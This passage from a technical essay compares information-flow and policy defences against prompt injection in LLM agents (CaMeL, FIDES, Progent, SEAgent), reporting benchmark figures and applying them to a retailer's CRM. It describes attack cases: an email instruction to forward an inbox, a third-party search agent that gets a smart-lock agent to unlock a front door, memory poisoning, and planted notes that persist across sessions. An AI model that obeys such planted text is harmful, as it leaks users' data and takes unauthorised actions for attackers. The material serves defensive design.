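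A policy could use CaMeL's labels to block any ID that came from a guest's message, but it would also block the daughter's real ID if that came from the same message. The owner's request depends on a fact from an untrusted source, and keeping that source away from the planning model doesn't make the fact reliable.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, doesn't require a complete plan at the start. It shows the planning model a tool's result if the result is at least as trustworthy as what the model has already read. Otherwise it stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents, so the model's permissions don't shrink.

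Sometimes the model needs part of the untrusted content to choose its next step. For example, a user might ask the agent to check three emails and create a calendar entry for any meeting request. FIDES can ask a quarantined model whether there is a request and restrict the answer to yes or no. The answer still comes from untrusted text, but it carries only one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. A firm may therefore decide to let the session keep its permissions.

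Before a tool call with significant effects, FIDES checks that no untrusted text influenced the decision to make the call. A separate rule checks that the recipients are permitted to read the data. Firms can also set different requirements for each argument. For example, a firm might require the recipient of a message to come from a trusted source but allow untrusted text in the message itself.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals. An unprotected agent carried out 152 attacks. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. The researchers had labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels were certain to cover the attacks. A firm has to choose its labels without knowing where an attacker will plant text.

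The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The "simple agent with checks" tracks labels but reads every tool result directly, so its permissions shrink quickly.

| Task area | No defence | Simple agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
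| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Hiding untrusted text recovered about 8 of the 42 percentage points that the simple agent lost. It made results worse on travel tasks, because the checks already allowed many of the necessary tools after untrusted reads, while GPT-4o struggled with variables. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, handled variables better and raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Both models are now old, so current ones may lose less.

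A better model can't recover every lost task. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file made the session untrusted, and the checks then correctly blocked a payment. The researchers did not use the restricted yes-or-no answers in these tests, so the figures don't show how many more tasks such answers would allow.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy of rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Progent doesn't track where data came from or who may read it.

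In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. At first the policy only lets the agent search for that email. One task on the list is to send a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, "alice", the policy narrows to allow messages only to that name. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, but the policy has no rule allowing the agent to send email.

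Ordinary software compares each proposed policy with the old one by checking whether any tool call exists that only the new one allows. If not, the new policy is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. If such a call exists, the proposal is an expansion and needs approval. Let C(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Between approvals:

C(P₁) ⊇ C(P₂) ⊇ C(P₃) ⊇ …

This resembles the shrinking set in P(t), but Progent narrows the policy when the agent learns what the task requires, whether or not the source is trustworthy.

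On AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, a set of ten agent scenarios, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion stayed about the same. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of permissions to imitate a careless user. With human review, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

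Most of the protection came from the first policy. When the researchers kept it fixed for the whole session, attackers succeeded in 2.5% of AgentDojo cases. Progent also helped newer models that were already more resistant to planted text. With Claude Sonnet 4, successful attacks fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such policies, and that an update based on malicious text may relax the limits. Progent can detect such an expansion, but someone has to refuse it. The same paper notes that Progent doesn't cover attacks on text outputs, a limitation Shi and colleagues acknowledge. If the retailer's agent answers in a chat window, the answer isn't a tool call, so Progent doesn't check it. If the agent replies by email, a rule can restrict the recipient but can't identify whose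 private details the model has put in the message.

### SEAgent and the smart lock

SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, records how information passes between users, agents, tools and databases as a graph, then checks the graph for forbidden paths. Labels describe how trustworthy a source is, how sensitive an action is and whether the data is personal. One rule blocks a moderately or highly sensitive change if the path to it began with an unvetted outside source.

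The graph includes messages between agents, so SEAgent can detect a confused deputy among them. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this with a search agent that a user had installed from a third party. Hidden instructions made it ask a smart-lock agent to open the front door before each search. The search agent had no door tool, but without SEAgent, the other agents received its message and the lock agent unlocked the door. When SEAgent was running, it had labelled the search agent as unvetted and the door tool as highly sensitive, so it detected the path from one to the other and blocked the call. This was a single case study because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for such attacks.

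SEAgent reduced the success rate of planted-text attacks on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero. It also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, a benchmark that Ji and colleagues extended with poisoned databases. Without a defence, up to 80% of the poisoned-database attacks succeeded, depending on the kind of harm.

Ji and colleagues measured ordinary performance on a different benchmark, API-Bank, so their results don't show how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the same rules would block. On API-Bank tasks that fit in one request, SEAgent was about as accurate and fast as an unprotected agent, and it wrongly blocked only two tasks. With its memory component running, average accuracy fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, and accuracy on tasks that needed two tools fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. Responses took 3.1 to 5.8 seconds instead of about 2, and the model processed roughly a third more text.

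The memory component can also save work in longer tasks by leaving out irrelevant history. In simulated travel and mortgage tasks with several agents, SEAgent used 32% and 39% less text, respectively, than an unprotected system. The researchers turned off the security rules for this comparison, but they report that checking the rules adds only a few milliseconds.

The four systems differ in what they track and in how researchers tested them:

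| System | What it tracks | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Sources and readers of each value | Nearly none on AgentDojo | Comparable with an unprotected agent, by one account |
| FIDES | Trustworthiness and readers of messages and values | 152 → 0 on AgentDojo | 84.3% → 50.0% on AgentDojo |
| Progent | Tool calls only | 39.9% → 1.0% on AgentDojo | About the same |
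| SEAgent | Paths between users, agents, tools and databases | 39.14% → 0% on AgentDojo | 72.97% → 68.29% on API-Bank, with memory |

### When every source is untrusted

Biba saw that a program under his low-water-mark rule could block its own work by reading a file that left it unable to change other files it needed to change. The only remedy was to restart the program. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann similarly object that history-based access control, though safe, may stop authorized code from running. Abadi and Fournet had rejected full information-flow control as often too restrictive and impractical for general-purpose systems.

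This problem is common in a CRM because customers write much of its content. Support tickets, complaint forms and delivery notes may all include text from outsiders. If reading that text makes a session untrusted, the employee's agent will lose most of its permissions within a few steps. The retailer can make the agent useful again by letting customer text trigger more actions, but then planted text can do more damage.

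Splitting the work into smaller sessions reduces the loss. The retailer could have one session, with no access to anything else, classify each lead and return only a category from a short list, such as "new customer", "complaint" or "spam". A second session with broader permissions would receive the category but not the lead. A stranger could still get a lead put in the wrong category, so this works only if the action that follows from each category is harmless.

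### Labels lost between sessions

Planted text can remain after the session that first read it ends. Suppose the employee's agent summarises a stranger's lead, repeats a planted instruction in the summary, and saves the summary as a note on a customer account. Next week another session opens the note, and the CRM shows that the firm's own agent wrote it. If the system treats internal notes as trusted, P(t) doesn't shrink when the session reads the note.

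SEAgent prevents this for its own memory. Ji and colleagues explain that keeping the whole graph between requests would cause false alarms, because an earlier web search would seem to have influenced an unrelated request. But if the system cleared only the graph, it would miss instructions still in the conversation. SEAgent therefore clears both the graph and the conversation. A language model then selects relevant earlier messages and tool results, and the system restores their connections in the graph.

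This memory does not include notes in the CRM. When a later session reads a note, SEAgent uses the CRM tool's label, which is the same for every note. The retailer would have to store each note's sources and permitted readers with it, and copy both to anything an agent writes using that note. Biba considered a similar rule that lowered a file's level after a less trusted program changed it. He concluded that the rule would reveal improper changes without preventing them, and that careless use could eventually reduce every file to the lowest level.

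The test results above provide little evidence about this risk. Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests attacks across sessions. One attack in the survey, MINJA, planted entries in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries and succeeded in 98.2% of attempts. A stranger who can email the retailer can also send ordinary queries, so an agent that remembers past conversations should keep strangers' text out of what it recalls for other people.

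### Writing the policies

Somebody has to decide which actions content from each source may trigger. Ji and colleagues labelled 74 tools for AgentDojo by having a language model draft the labels and people correct them. A firm would have to label its own tools, including any it adds later.

SEAgent's two false alarms on API-Bank occurred because Wikipedia was labelled "unfiltered". The agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment, and SEAgent blocked it. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would remove the false alarms, but it would also allow text planted on Wikipedia to trigger sensitive actions, since anyone can edit most of its pages.

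When no rule covers a call, Progent blocks it, which may stop legitimate work until someone complains. SEAgent allows the call, so the missing rule may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

Labels can also be too coarse. One of SEAgent's example rules forbids sending email after the agent has used a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. If the order tool were labeled as returning such data, the rule would stop the agent from emailing Ana about her own order, because the label describes the tool and not the customer whose order it returned. CaMeL and FIDES can label individual values with their permitted readers, but the CRM has to supply the right names.

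### A stranger who needs private data

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all assume the initial request can be trusted, but at the retailer that request is a stranger's email. If the retailer installed CaMeL without changing this assumption, the privileged model could turn a demand for 100 customer records into a plan to retrieve them. Progent's model could write a policy that allowed the same retrieval. Ji and colleagues consider malicious users, but they rely on keeping each user's history separate and did not test that protection in their main experiments.

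The retailer should instead treat the email as untrusted data and write its own trusted request, such as a fixed procedure for handling questions about orders. It can also use Progent to add permanent rules that no request may override. It still has to check replies, because FIDES by default treats answers to the user as harmless, which is reasonable when the user is an employee but not when the user is a stranger. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES can check answers too.

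The retailer still can't tell from any of this whether the email came from Ana. If she needs a reply at a new address, the session needs a permission it doesn't have, and reading more sources can't add it. Ordinary software has to verify her and grant the permission explicitly, much as Abadi and Fournet let code restore its rights.

Granting the permission in a new session is safer than restoring it in the old one. Verifying Ana doesn't make everything in the old session trustworthy, because she may have forwarded an email that contains text planted by somebody else. The new session should start with her verified customer ID and the order number, but not the original email, and should be able to read only her record.
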